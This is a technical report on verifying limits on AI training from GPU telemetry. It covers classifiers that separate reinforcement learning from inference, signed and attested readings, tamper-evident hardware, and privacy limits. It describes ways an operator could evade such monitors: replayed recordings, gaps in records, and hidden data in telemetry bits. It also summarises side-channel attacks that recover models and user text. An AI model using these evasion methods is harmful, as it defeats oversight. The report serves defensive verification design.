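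These figures may not apply to reinforcement learning. The disguises switch quickly between training and inference, but a reinforcement-learning system can spend minutes on each, so a single window may contain only one.

### What a classifier would probably make of each chip

The predictions in this part are inferences, not measurements.

A classifier would probably label a chip that only generates rollouts as inference. That label would be correct under Kimpson's definition of training, which requires an optimizer update. Morrison and colleagues describe their generating chips as functionally identical to a large inference service. Following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, Kimpson also built a classifier from 300 new recordings, and it flagged none of the text generation in a later test. However, Kimpson had set its alarm threshold partly using text generation, which made false alarms there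 less likely.

Comparing the chip's power pattern with its declared work might not reveal reinforcement learning. If the prover has declared text generation with a particular model, rollouts from that model are the same kind of work. The check would raise an alarm only if something else, such as much longer answers, changed the power pattern.

A training chip should be easier to recognise, but only while it is working. In the largest run by Chen and colleagues, a cycle took about 263 seconds. If each cycle has one optimizer update, only about one in 53 five-second windows can contain it. The other windows from the training phase contain forward and backward passes without an update. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by choosing the number of batches per update, usually four, so that every training recording included at least one complete update. Nobody has tested their classifier on a long series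 of backward passes without an update.

Detection also depends on the length of the window. If a training chip is idle for 75 per cent of a 263-second cycle, as the chips for Olmo 3 were, it works for about 66 seconds in each cycle. That fills 13 five-second windows but only two 30-second windows. An alarm that requires three flagged windows out of five could therefore miss the training with 30-second windows.

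Some of the work on training chips also looks like inference. Sharma and colleagues describe a stage that runs finished answers through the model to calculate each token's probability. This stage needs only a forward pass, so it should resemble prompt processing, which some classifiers confuse with training.

When the same chip alternates between generation and training, its label should change during each cycle. In *RollPacker*'s measurements, training took up about 22 per cent of the time. Suppose Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performed as well on this training as on the work in its main test, where it caught 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the rest. In an hour of 120 windows, it would raise:

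26.4 × 0.989 + 93.6 × 0.0306 ≈ 29 flags

A chip that only ran inference would produce about four. The verifier could easily see the difference, unless the classifier consistently misclassified that chip's inference program.

*CTRL* (2026) describes another setup where the same chips generate and train at the same time. Kimpson tested something similar by running training and inference as two programs on one GPU, with training given a target share of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The check against declared work flagged every training window at all three shares. Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers disagreed about the 50 per cent run, so the result for a system like *CTRL* would depend heavily on the choice of detector.

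### Why a whole cluster gives more information

Measurements from a whole cluster can show how the chips work together. When separate groups of chips generate outputs and train the model, one group has a steady load, the other has bursts, and weights are transferred between them. Each of these patterns could occur without reinforcement learning, but their timing shows that they are connected.

Suppose each burst of training ends within ten seconds before a large transfer to the generating chips. With a cycle of 263 seconds, an unrelated transfer would fall in that ten-second interval about 3.8 per cent of the time. Five unrelated transfers in a row would do so with a probability of:

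(10 / 263)^5 ≈ 8 × 10^−8

That is about 1 in 13 million, and five cycles take only 22 minutes. The calculation assumes the transfers are independent. Two permitted jobs on the same timetable could coincide every time, so the verifier would also have to learn how the operator schedules its work.

A single meter for the whole building would lose most of this information. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for a rhythm of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, hundreds of times faster than a cycle of several minutes. The faster rhythm might still appear during bursts of training, but much less clearly. If there were as many training chips as generating chips, the power figures for Olmo 3 imply that the training chips would draw only 18 to 27 per cent of the total. In simulation, the detector still worked when training drew a smaller share of the power, but the researchers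 did not test a rhythm that stops for minutes at a time.

The verifier would therefore do better with separate measurements for each group of chips and a common clock, so that it can compare their timing. If the same chips both generate and train, the verifier would look for many chips switching from one kind of work to the other at the same time.

### Permitted work that looks similar

Several ordinary jobs show some of the same signs as reinforcement learning. The table lists the differences a verifier should expect based on how the jobs work, but nobody has measured how reliably those differences distinguish ordinary jobs from reinforcement learning.

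| Permitted work | What it has in common with reinforcement learning | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a model | A large flow of weights to the chips | Happens when a service starts or expands |
| Deploying a new version | Every copy of the model receives new weights | Usually happens days or weeks apart, not minutes |
| Moving inference caches | Heavy traffic from one group of chips to another | Follows user requests, and each cache goes only where it is needed |
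| Large-scale sampling | Many answers to the same prompt | The weights stay the same |
| Generating synthetic data | Long periods of text generation at high load | The weights stay the same |
| Running evaluations | Automatic scoring, and chips that go idle while the longest answers finish | The weights stay the same, and the job ends when the questions run out |

A detector that relied on generation and scoring alone would confuse reinforcement learning with some data preparation. Morrison and colleagues used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3. Some of this work identified problems that the model already solved too often to learn much from during reinforcement learning. This filtering generates and scores answers as reinforcement learning does, but it never changes the model.

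High, steady chip use is not a reliable sign either. In *Singularity-Bench*, inference also kept all four GPUs busy for long periods, but reinforcement learning did not.

A verifier could keep a list of harmless patterns for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for known noise from their instruments. But *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* points out that an operator who knew the list could make training resemble a listed pattern.

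### Does generating rollouts count as training?

Generating a rollout and answering a user involve the same computation, so even a perfect classifier could not determine whether a rollout counts as training. The rollout becomes part of training only when the system uses it to update a model. A rule that bans training but allows inference therefore has to state whether it allows rollouts.

The answer depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart distinguish rules on pretraining, later training and inference. They focus on pretraining partly because the computing power it uses is sometimes a proxy for danger, though they call it a highly imperfect one. Pretraining also tends to need the most computing power, which makes it easier to monitor. If a small amount of further training could make a widely available model dangerous, the verifier would have to watch much smaller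 groups of chips.

A rule could measure reinforcement learning in at least four ways:

| What the rule counts | Are rollouts included? | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer updates | No | How many updates the training chips made |
| Total compute | Yes, if the rule says so | How many operations all the chips performed, and for which job |
| Weight changes | No | Whether the stored model changed without permission |
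| Attested reinforcement learning | Depends on the unit | What secure hardware recorded |

Counting updates matches what current detectors look for, but updates vary in size. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the researchers trained a small language model with a varying number of batches per update, which cut the number of updates to about a third. The model needed 267 per cent more data to reach the same quality. Limiting the number of updates would therefore be a poor way to limit how much a model learns.

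Total compute is closer to existing policy. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a threshold of this kind can miss reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3 shows. Morrison and colleagues report that the training chips processed about 18.7 billion tokens during reinforcement learning of the reasoning model with 32 billion weights. By the usual estimates, if the generating chips produced the same number of tokens:

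training: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 18.7 × 10^9 ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 operations

rollouts: 2 × 32 × 10^9 × 18.7 × 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 operations

The total of 4.8 × 10^21 operations is below the 10^22 threshold at which monitoring begins in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Including the rollouts would not raise the total to that threshold. Including experiments might, because they made up 91 to 93 per cent of the computing that Morrison and colleagues spent on reinforcement learning. If the same share applied to this model, the total would be about 5 to 7 × 10^22 operations.

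A verifier who knew only how long the chips ran would reach a figure roughly 30 times the estimate from tokens. The final stages of training the reasoning model, mostly reinforcement learning, took about 97,000 GPU-hours. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the chips could have performed 1.4 × 10^23 operations in that time. Power readings alone would not resolve the difference, because Kimpson and colleagues found that they place only a loose limit on total compute.

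Weight changes are the closest match to what a rule against improving models is meant to prevent, but current detectors can flag training even when the weights stay the same. When Kimpson ran training that discarded every update, the check flagged every window, just as it did for real training. Hashes of the weights could distinguish the two cases. A rule would still have to allow approved new versions and cover added weights, such as those in LoRA.

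Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose a more direct source of evidence, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate security processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and make verifiable statements about the chip's work. One example is a statement of how much reinforcement learning a developer performed. The developer could also prove that it had stayed within a limit without revealing the exact amount. A rule would have to specify the unit, such as updates, tokens or operations, and the processor would need a reliable way to recognise it.

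Baker and colleagues suggest extending verification from training to large-scale inference. If operators had to declare both, labeling a job as training or inference would matter less, because the verifier could check each large job against its declaration. Whichever measure a rule uses, telemetry from declared compute cannot rule out updates computed elsewhere.

### A test that could settle the question

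A convincing test would need labelled recordings of real reinforcement learning, together with permitted work that resembles it as closely as possible. The labels should state what each chip was doing and when each update and weight transfer took place. The test should include:

- **All three layouts.** The recordings should cover chips that alternate, separate groups that take turns, and separate groups that overlap. Runs like those in *CTRL* would make a useful fourth case.
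- **Matched inference.** The same model should answer the same prompts on the same chips, with the same scoring but no training. Further controls should discard every update, or reload unchanged weights at the usual intervals. These would show which sign the detector relies on.
- **Several cluster sizes.** Results from one server may not apply to hundreds of chips, where delays and network traffic are different.
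- **Held-out algorithms.** A detector built from one reinforcement-learning method should face others that it has not seen. The test should also hold out models and answer lengths. In *CTRL*, switching a model to longer reasoning produced twelve times as many tokens per step from the same number of answers.
- **A fixed false positive rate.** The researchers should set the alarm threshold on one group of permitted jobs, then measure both false alarms and detection on new recordings.

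Sharma and colleagues showed that much of this is practical. They measured power in all three layouts on groups of 16 to 80 chips, using two models and two generations of Nvidia hardware. All the runs used GRPO, so data on other algorithms would have to come from elsewhere, and researchers would also need to add matched inference runs.

Establishing the false positive rate may take the most computing time. Suppose the verifier wants fewer than 1 per cent of permitted clusters to trigger an alarm on any day. The 3/n rule of thumb implies that the researchers would need 300 independent days of cluster recordings without a false alarm, or about 460,000 chip-hours for clusters of 64 chips.

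Public computing centres could supply much of this by recording their ordinary work. A proposal for an open compute verification observatory would have these centres publish their chips' counters with labels describing each job, and later add power and network measurements. Publicly funded projects that build open models could offer both large clusters and labelled data, whereas leading AI companies may not share labelled data and independent researchers lack large clusters.

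The proposed starting point is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia accelerators, on which researchers are developing the open model Apertus. A machine of that size runs for 460,000 chip-hours in about two days, but this would not provide 300 independent examples because many chips would be running the same few programs. The observatory would need recordings from many jobs and several centres, including reinforcement-learning runs carried out for the purpose if the centres did not already have them.

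Participation would be voluntary, so the data would come mainly from operators whom nobody suspects of cheating. Researchers could use it to measure how often a detector mistakes honest work for reinforcement learning, but they would still have to create and test disguised runs themselves. The proposal also acknowledges that companies might present voluntary sharing as a substitute for real verification.

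## How can a verifier know that the readings are real?

Even a perfect classifier is useless if the prover can choose which readings it receives. Suppose an operator records a day of permitted inference, then trains a model on the same chips while sending the verifier the recording. The classifier would correctly label the recorded inference but miss the training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, therefore separates monitoring, which produces a report of what happened, from verification, which produces evidence that the report is true.

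### The path of a reading

A counter reading passes through several stages before the verifier can use it. The table shows who controls each stage when the prover owns the chips.

| Stage | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures current, temperature or activity | The manufacturer builds it; the prover has physical access |
| Firmware | Turns the measurement into a counter value | Nvidia writes and signs it |
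| Driver and NVML library | Pass the value to programs on the host | Nvidia writes them; the prover installs and runs them |
| Monitoring program | Collects the values and sends them | Nvidia or the verifier may write it; the prover runs it |
| Network | Carries the values out of the data centre | The prover, at least as far as the edge of the site |
| Verifier's server | Runs the classifier | The verifier |

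The prover can interfere most easily with the driver, the monitoring program and the network, because this takes only software. *Real-Time Multi-Modal Subcomponent-Level Measurements for Trustworthy System Monitoring and Malware Detection* (2025) argues that, on any computer, someone with enough access can corrupt any reading that the machine's own software collects, even in the operating system's kernel.

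A signature protects readings only from changes made after they are signed. If the monitoring program signs them, the prover can still change them in the driver, before they reach the program. If firmware inside the chip signs them, any later change makes the signature invalid. But no signature helps if the prover has physically altered the sensor, because the chip would then sign a false measurement.

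### Three protections

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a verifier needs before it can rely on their classifier against a prover who owns the hardware:

1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program gets the counter values from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
2. **Signed telemetry.** A key in the hardware signs the readings together with a nonce, so that nobody can replace them on the way or send old ones again.
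3. **Verified start-up.** The chip or host checks the monitoring software before running it.

Rahman and Tajdari did not test any of these protections.

The read path matters because a secure key does not make the data true. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that nobody can trust a signing module's output if its input is corrupt, however well the module works. They also note that chips already count arithmetic operations and data transfers to help programmers, but users can reset these counts. A verifier would need secure meters that users could reset only under agreed conditions, such as when renewing a licence.

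Verified start-up usually works as a chain. A small program that the maker built permanently into the chip checks the firmware's signature before starting it. The firmware then checks the next program, and so on up to the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari want the check to include the classifier itself, since a prover could otherwise install one that labels everything as inference. The chip should also reject outdated firmware, which may have a valid signature but contain a flaw that the maker has since fixed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common solution, in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and runs only newer firmware.

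### One signed record

With these protections in place, a chip could send a record like this every 30 seconds:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Chip 4,711 | Presenting one chip's readings as another's |
| Time window | 14:00:00 to 14:00:30 | Presenting readings from one period as those of another |
| Sequence number | 1,051,200 | Leaving out a record or sending it twice |
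| Nonce | A random number that the verifier sent at 14:00:30 | Signing the record in advance or reusing an old one |
| Readings | Nine counters, read 30 times | Proving only that the chip is switched on, not what it is doing |
| Signature | Computed with the chip's key over all the other fields | Changing any field afterwards |

The nonce proves that the signature is new, but not that the readings are. If the prover could give the chip a stored recording to sign, a fresh nonce would make the old data look current. The verifier therefore also depends on the protected read path and on a clock that the operator cannot change.

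The chip must keep its sequence number through a power cut, or the prover could reset the count by restarting the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value without power. Saving every new value would wear out the memory if the count rose quickly, so a chip might save the value once an hour and skip ahead after a restart. With a record every 30 seconds, it would have to skip up to 120 numbers, and the verifier could not tell a power cut from an hour of deleted records. A capacitor solves this by storing enough energy for the chip to save the exact value as it shuts down.

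The verifier also needs a strict rule for missing records. If it tolerated gaps of 1 per cent, or about 14 minutes per chip per day, the gaps across 10,000 chips would add up to 2,400 chip-hours a day. A prover who could use all of that time for training, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations a day. A training run at that rate would pass the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in three days and its ban at 10^24 in less than ten months. Short gaps at different times on different chips would be hard to use for one training run, but the prover might be able to make them coincide.

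A verifier with a complete series of records can tell both which chip was running and what it was doing, because each record ties the evidence about the workload to one registered chip and a particular half-minute. If the chips' clocks are synchronised, the verifier could also compare records from many chips to look for the coordinated timing of reinforcement learning. None of this works for a chip whose key the prover has extracted.

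### Using the security features that chips already have

Recent Nvidia accelerators offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. A TEE could run the monitoring software, prove which version is running and sign its output.

Petrie and Aarne think this would be relatively quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access to the chips. They think it may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the protection. It could also serve for an international agreement while engineers develop something stronger. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, finds it unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable.

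A TEE also does not force the operator to use it. A developer could run other software outside the protected area, so the verifier would have to treat missing records as a possible violation.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the technology as still needing research before regulators could use it on accelerators, mainly because the versions it reviewed did not support work spread across several GPUs. By September, according to *Beyond Training*, Google Cloud was selling virtual machines with this protection, but neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offered it to customers.

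### Adding a separate processor

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would not rely on the accelerator to monitor itself. They would use a separate security processor beside each chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor could be much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers could publish the design for both sides to inspect.

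Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put it:

- **In the accelerator itself.** This gives the best access to data and the best protection, but needs the manufacturer's help and cannot improve existing chips.
- **In the network card.** The processor would see all the data that enters or leaves through the card, and a company other than the accelerator's maker could build it.
- **In existing firmware.** Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processors for jobs such as managing the chip. Reprogramming them would be faster than building new hardware, but Nvidia would have to sign the new firmware.

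Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding integrated hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. A prototype that measures power already exists.

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with strong political support.

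Rival states would still have to agree on who makes the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest developing it jointly, with a written justification for every design choice, so that neither side can easily hide a weakness. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. In the paper's example, this would raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent. A state allied with neither side could trust the device as long as it did not expect the two sides to conspire.

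Inspectors would also have to check the finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 were. Aarne and Petrie therefore combine sampling with cameras and inspectors in the factories.

### Sealing the chips

A tamper-evident enclosure can still be opened, but opening it leaves signs that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and reacts, for instance by deleting its keys. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, where the aim is to detect cheating rather than prevent it. Relying on tamper evidence requires the verifier to be able to inspect the chips.

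Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small security processors. Petrie and Aarne know of four devices with the highest rating under a US government standard. No one has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures. AI chips are harder to enclose because some produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for tools. On LessWrong, jonathan h describes how the company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware.

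Repairs are another difficulty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses data from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. If every failure required a repair, someone would have to open a sealed rack of 72 chips about once a month, and a sealed server of eight chips about every nine months. Smaller enclosures need opening less often, but there are more of them to inspect.

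Tamper sensors can also raise false alarms. If each chip's sensor did so once in ten years, 10,000 chips would produce almost three false alarms a day. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large training run if the enclosure reacts to them automatically.

### Letting the verifier bring its own instruments

A verifier that owns the current probe or network meter does not have to trust the chip's firmware, but the prover may fear that the instrument collects more than the two sides agreed to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses both concerns with a network device in which a processor trusted by the verifier hashes the traffic. A passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only hashes leave the site. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm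 that the prover's equipment has not changed the hashes.

When the device needs a random number, each party commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither party can choose the result. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet tested the complete design.

To check power readings, each party could clamp its own coil around the same cable and compare the recordings. The verifier would still have to confirm that the cable supplies the registered chip and that the chip has no other supply. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore requires physical security. Guards and inspectors check that the equipment is in place and correctly wired, and the design never relies on seals or signing keys alone. MIRI's *Suppressing Side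 Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment, used with surprise inspections, would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's price, excluding the inspectors' pay.

| Approach | Readiness | Cost | What the verifier must trust | What the prover must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale, but not ready for regulators to rely on | Already in recent chips; may slow some work | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to physical attack | The chip maker and the monitoring program |
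| FlexHEG | Early prototype; 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware | Target of 1–2%, or up to 20% with strong support | The processor's design, factory and enclosure | That the processor contains no back door |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | In development for AI chips | No firm price; repairs become harder | Its own inspectors and the seals | The inspectors and whatever is inside the enclosure |
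| Verifier's own instruments | Power probes tested on single chips; network device not yet built | A few months of engineering for a demonstration network device | The installation, and that nothing bypasses it | That the instruments record only what both sides agreed |

Most of the eight proposed international agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) rely more on people than on chips. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. Four include both on-chip and off-chip checks, and the other four include neither. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to cut power to the chips when monitoring leaves too much doubt.

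### Checking reported power against the wall socket

A verifier can also compare measurements that a prover would have to falsify separately. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 5080. While it ran 49 workloads, they recorded the GPU's reported power and used a smart plug to measure the whole computer's draw at the wall. This gave them 13,571 pairs of readings, with a correlation of 0.878. For the 13 workloads without any disguise, the correlation was 0.895, and the best-fitting line was:

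wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

The 76 watts cover the rest of the computer. The typical error was 38 watts.

Suppose the GPU draws 300 watts but the prover reports 100. The wall meter should show about 367 watts, but the verifier would expect 173 from the report. The difference is five times the typical error, so the verifier would notice. If the prover reported 250 watts instead, the difference would be only 49 watts, and a single reading would not reveal the false report.

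A high correlation alone would not expose a prover who always reported half the true power, because the two measurements would still rise and fall together. The verifier also has to check the slope of the line relating them, but the slope depends on the rest of the computer too. With the disguised workloads included, it rose from 0.97 to 1.50 because some disguises used the host's processor heavily. A prover who reported about 65 per cent of the GPU's true power would produce a similar slope. Separate meters for the GPU and the host would let the verifier distinguish these cases.

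The extra processor activity was itself useful evidence. The computer used 68 to 80 watts beyond the GPU's reported power during ordinary AI and scientific work, compared with 180 to 230 watts during four kinds of disguised training. The wall meter measures this additional power use, which the GPU's counters do not cover.

Nobody falsified any readings in this experiment, so it shows that unaltered measurements agree but doesn't show how often the comparison would catch a forgery. The test also involved only one desktop computer. On a server with eight GPUs, a meter would check only their total power, so a prover could misreport how much each chip used as long as the total was correct. Accurate power figures also don't show that the memory or utilisation figures reported with them are accurate.

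### More sensors, and a test against attackers

Rahman's next project adds sensors that do not depend on the computer's software. According to its page on the funding site Manifund, it does so because a prover could use weaknesses in Nvidia's libraries, or in any operating system running beside the workload, to insert false readings. Rahman plans to monitor six Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs with a current coil, magnetic and temperature sensors, a thermal camera and microphones, including one for ultrasound.

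The listed computing hardware costs about $11,200. The sensors and the equipment to run them, including a $650 3D printer, cost about $1,900, or roughly $320 per GPU. Manifund has approved the project, but Rahman does not appear to have published results as of early December 2026. Even good results would need repeating in a data centre, where microphones would pick up thousands of other machines and many chips use liquid cooling instead of fans.

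A second project would test signed readings against people trying to defeat them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. A separate module would start before the host computer, check the firmware of its components and sign the power readings. Another computer would compare these readings and other signals with a signed description of the declared job, then issue a receipt. A hash would link each receipt to the one before it, so changing an old receipt would break the chain.

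The institute would choose the attacks without showing Lucid Computing its plan. The attacks would include false power readings, forged attestation and physical tampering, and the results would become public whatever they were. Lucid Computing allows 18 months for the project and states that the system would not be good enough for a treaty.

One of its targets is to estimate the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. An error of 10 per cent is less than the output of two chips when there are 16, but it would be the output of 1,000 chips when there are 10,000. If each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, those 1,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

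## How can telemetry be limited to what verification needs?

A complete, signed record tied to one chip is good evidence for a verifier, but it would also interest a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a regulator who holds such data becomes a target for attackers. They add that leaks could speed up AI development by revealing breakthroughs to rival developers, and that even the fear of leaks could make developers hurry. The verifier therefore has to work out the least data it needs to check the rule.

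### What measurements have revealed

A side channel is a physical effect of computation, such as current draw, that reveals something about the computation. Security researchers have mostly studied side channels as a way to steal models. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes a magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable. A classifier used the sensor's signal to estimate the number and types of layers in the network the GPU was running, and other programs estimated each layer's settings.

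A sensor can work without touching the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked up radio signals from five models of consumer GPU at distances of up to 6 metres, even through walls. A GPU's memory traffic changes the strength of these signals, and different layers of a neural network use memory differently, so they could identify the layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0 per cent.

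Stealing the weights requires much finer measurements. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues held a probe close to the exposed silicon of a small Nvidia chip and took 20 billion samples a second. The chip was running a two-layer image network with eight-bit weights, so each weight had only 256 possible values. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict how the signal should vary for each value and choose the value that best matches the measurements. In exploratory tests on a larger GPU running a language model, they also found leakage a metre away, through glass.

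Some internal records can reveal a user's text. Many language models contain small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded which 4 of 32 experts handled each token in each of a model's 24 layers. They trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of known text, and it recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in new 32-token passages. Replacing some of the expert choices with random ones made the decoder less accurate but did not prevent it from recovering text.

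The decoder works because the expert choices contain up to 206 bits of information per token, more than the roughly 17.6 bits needed to pick one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088. Nuriyev and Kulp started from complete routing records, which an attacker would first have to obtain. *MoEcho* (2025) demonstrates one possible way to do this, using a GPU's performance counters, which tracked the load on each expert with a correlation of 0.993. These are detailed profiling counters, not the nine NVML readings that Rahman and Tajdari use.

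*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack closest to ordinary telemetry, which used only power and temperature. The attack read both about seven times a second through Nvidia's standard command-line tool, without administrator rights. From two-minute recordings, a classifier identified a language model's family, out of four, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. It also distinguished four models of one family every time by their number of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. Accuracy barely fell when the GPU ran another program at the same time.

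The language models were public and small, with at most about 3 billion weights, and the classifier had already seen examples of each. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could work out the design of an unknown leading model. But it used only two of the nine counters, and in response, Nvidia recommended switching telemetry off for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. That advice creates a problem for verification, because confidential computing is also one way to protect a verifier's readings from tampering.

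### Are readings private if they ignore content?

Rahman and Tajdari call NVML telemetry privacy-preserving because the counters never read a model's weights, training data or settings. The counters also produce too little data to reveal most of the text that a busy chip generates, which supports their claim. Nine four-byte readings a second come to 288 bits, while a chip that generates 2,000 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 201,088 produces about 35,000 bits of token choices. Even if the readings recorded nothing but text, they could hold less than 1 per cent of it, or a few per cent if the text were compressed. A 10 MHz probe produces 160 million bits a second, so this limit does not apply to it.

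Other secrets can leak through far less data. Memory use alone puts an upper limit on the size of a model. If memory use jumped from 60 to 75 GB on 5,000 chips overnight, a competitor could guess that the company had installed a larger model, perhaps weeks before the company announced it. Utilisation shows how many customers a service has and when they are active. The end of a long training run suggests that a product will launch soon, and a sudden rise in activity at a military data centre could be even more sensitive.

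A permanent chip identifier makes these inferences easier because it links readings over months. Someone who once learned that chip 4,711 was serving a particular bank could look through the chip's readings to see when the bank started using it, how fast that use grew and whether it stopped. "Content-agnostic", a term that Rahman and Tajdari also use, therefore describes such telemetry more accurately than "privacy-preserving".

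### What each limit costs

Reducing the volume of data limits how much can leak. The table compares five options.

| What leaves the site | Per chip per day | For 10,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MHz probe, two-byte samples | 1.7 TB | 17,000 TB |
| The same probe at 38,000 samples a second | 6.6 GB | 66 TB |
| Nine four-byte counters, once a second | 3.1 MB | 31 GB |
| Nine four-byte counters, once a minute | 52 kB | 520 MB |
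| One yes-or-no verdict an hour | 24 bits | 30 kB |

The volume of telemetry is only a rough guide to how much it reveals, since a single four-byte memory reading can reveal the size of a model. It therefore matters which readings the verifier keeps, as well as how many.

A verifier may not need the most revealing readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from inference without absolute levels of memory or power, so a verifier could have these readings converted into ratios and patterns on site and never receive the levels. This would make it less accurate at separating AI from other work, because that step does use levels. The published accuracy figures are for all nine counters, so a verifier that dropped some would have to measure accuracy again.

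**Slower sampling.** Gargiulo and Kulp found that their probe lost little accuracy at a much lower sampling rate, though that rate was still 38,000 samples a second. Rahman and Tajdari sampled about once a second and left other rates to future work. At one reading a minute, the 66-second training burst in the earlier example would produce only one or two readings, too few to show a recognisable pattern. Even slow sampling can hint at a model's size, however, because larger models usually draw more power on average, and the verifier can measure that average at any sampling rate.

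Deleting readings after a month limits what a thief can take in one break-in, but it also destroys evidence of violations that nobody has noticed yet. Counter readings are small enough to keep for longer, since a year of them from 10,000 chips takes up only about 11 TB. Recordings from 10 MHz probes on the same chips would fill over 6 million TB a year, so the verifier would have to analyse them immediately and discard most of them.

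Reporting only combined readings for a cluster of chips hides individual customers, but it also hides small training runs. Suppose 10,000 chips draw 600 watts each, and 100 of them switch to training, which draws 100 watts more per chip. The 6-megawatt total rises by 10 kilowatts, or 0.17 per cent, which ordinary changes in demand would easily hide. If totals were reported for each group of 100 chips and all the training took place in one group, that group's total would rise by 17 per cent. But if the operator put one training chip in each group, every total would again rise by only 0.17 per cent.

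An on-site classifier could read all the telemetry and release only a verdict of "training" or "no training" for each chip and hour. This protects the prover's information best, but the verifier has to trust a program that runs in the prover's building. If the prover copied the program, it could use the copy to test ways of disguising training, as the attacker did in Rahman and Tajdari's final round. The verifier also wouldn't learn why the classifier reached its verdict.

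Releasing only verdicts also makes it harder for a prover to smuggle data out through telemetry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* warns that a prover could hide messages in data that nobody can check, such as GPU temperatures and power readings, and recommends rules to limit how much of it leaves the site. If each chip reported nine readings a second and the prover controlled only the last bit of each, 10,000 chips could send about 1 GB a day to an accomplice who could read the stream. At that rate, the compact 3.3 GB weight update in the earlier example of reinforcement learning with a trillion-weight model would take about three and a half days to send.

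The verifier could check only a random 1 per cent of 30-second windows. A chip that trained for an hour would fill 120 windows, and the chance of seeing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99^120, or 70 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a chip that trained for a single window. The monitor would have to record every window, because the prover must not know in advance which ones the verifier will choose.

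**Different identifiers for different verifiers.** A chip could give each verifier its own identifier by hashing a secret number together with the verifier's name:

identifier = H(chip's secret, verifier's name)

Each verifier would see a different identifier for the same chip, and that identifier would stay the same over time, so two verifiers could not match their records. The chip would also need a separate key and certificate for each verifier, because a shared public key would let verifiers match their records.

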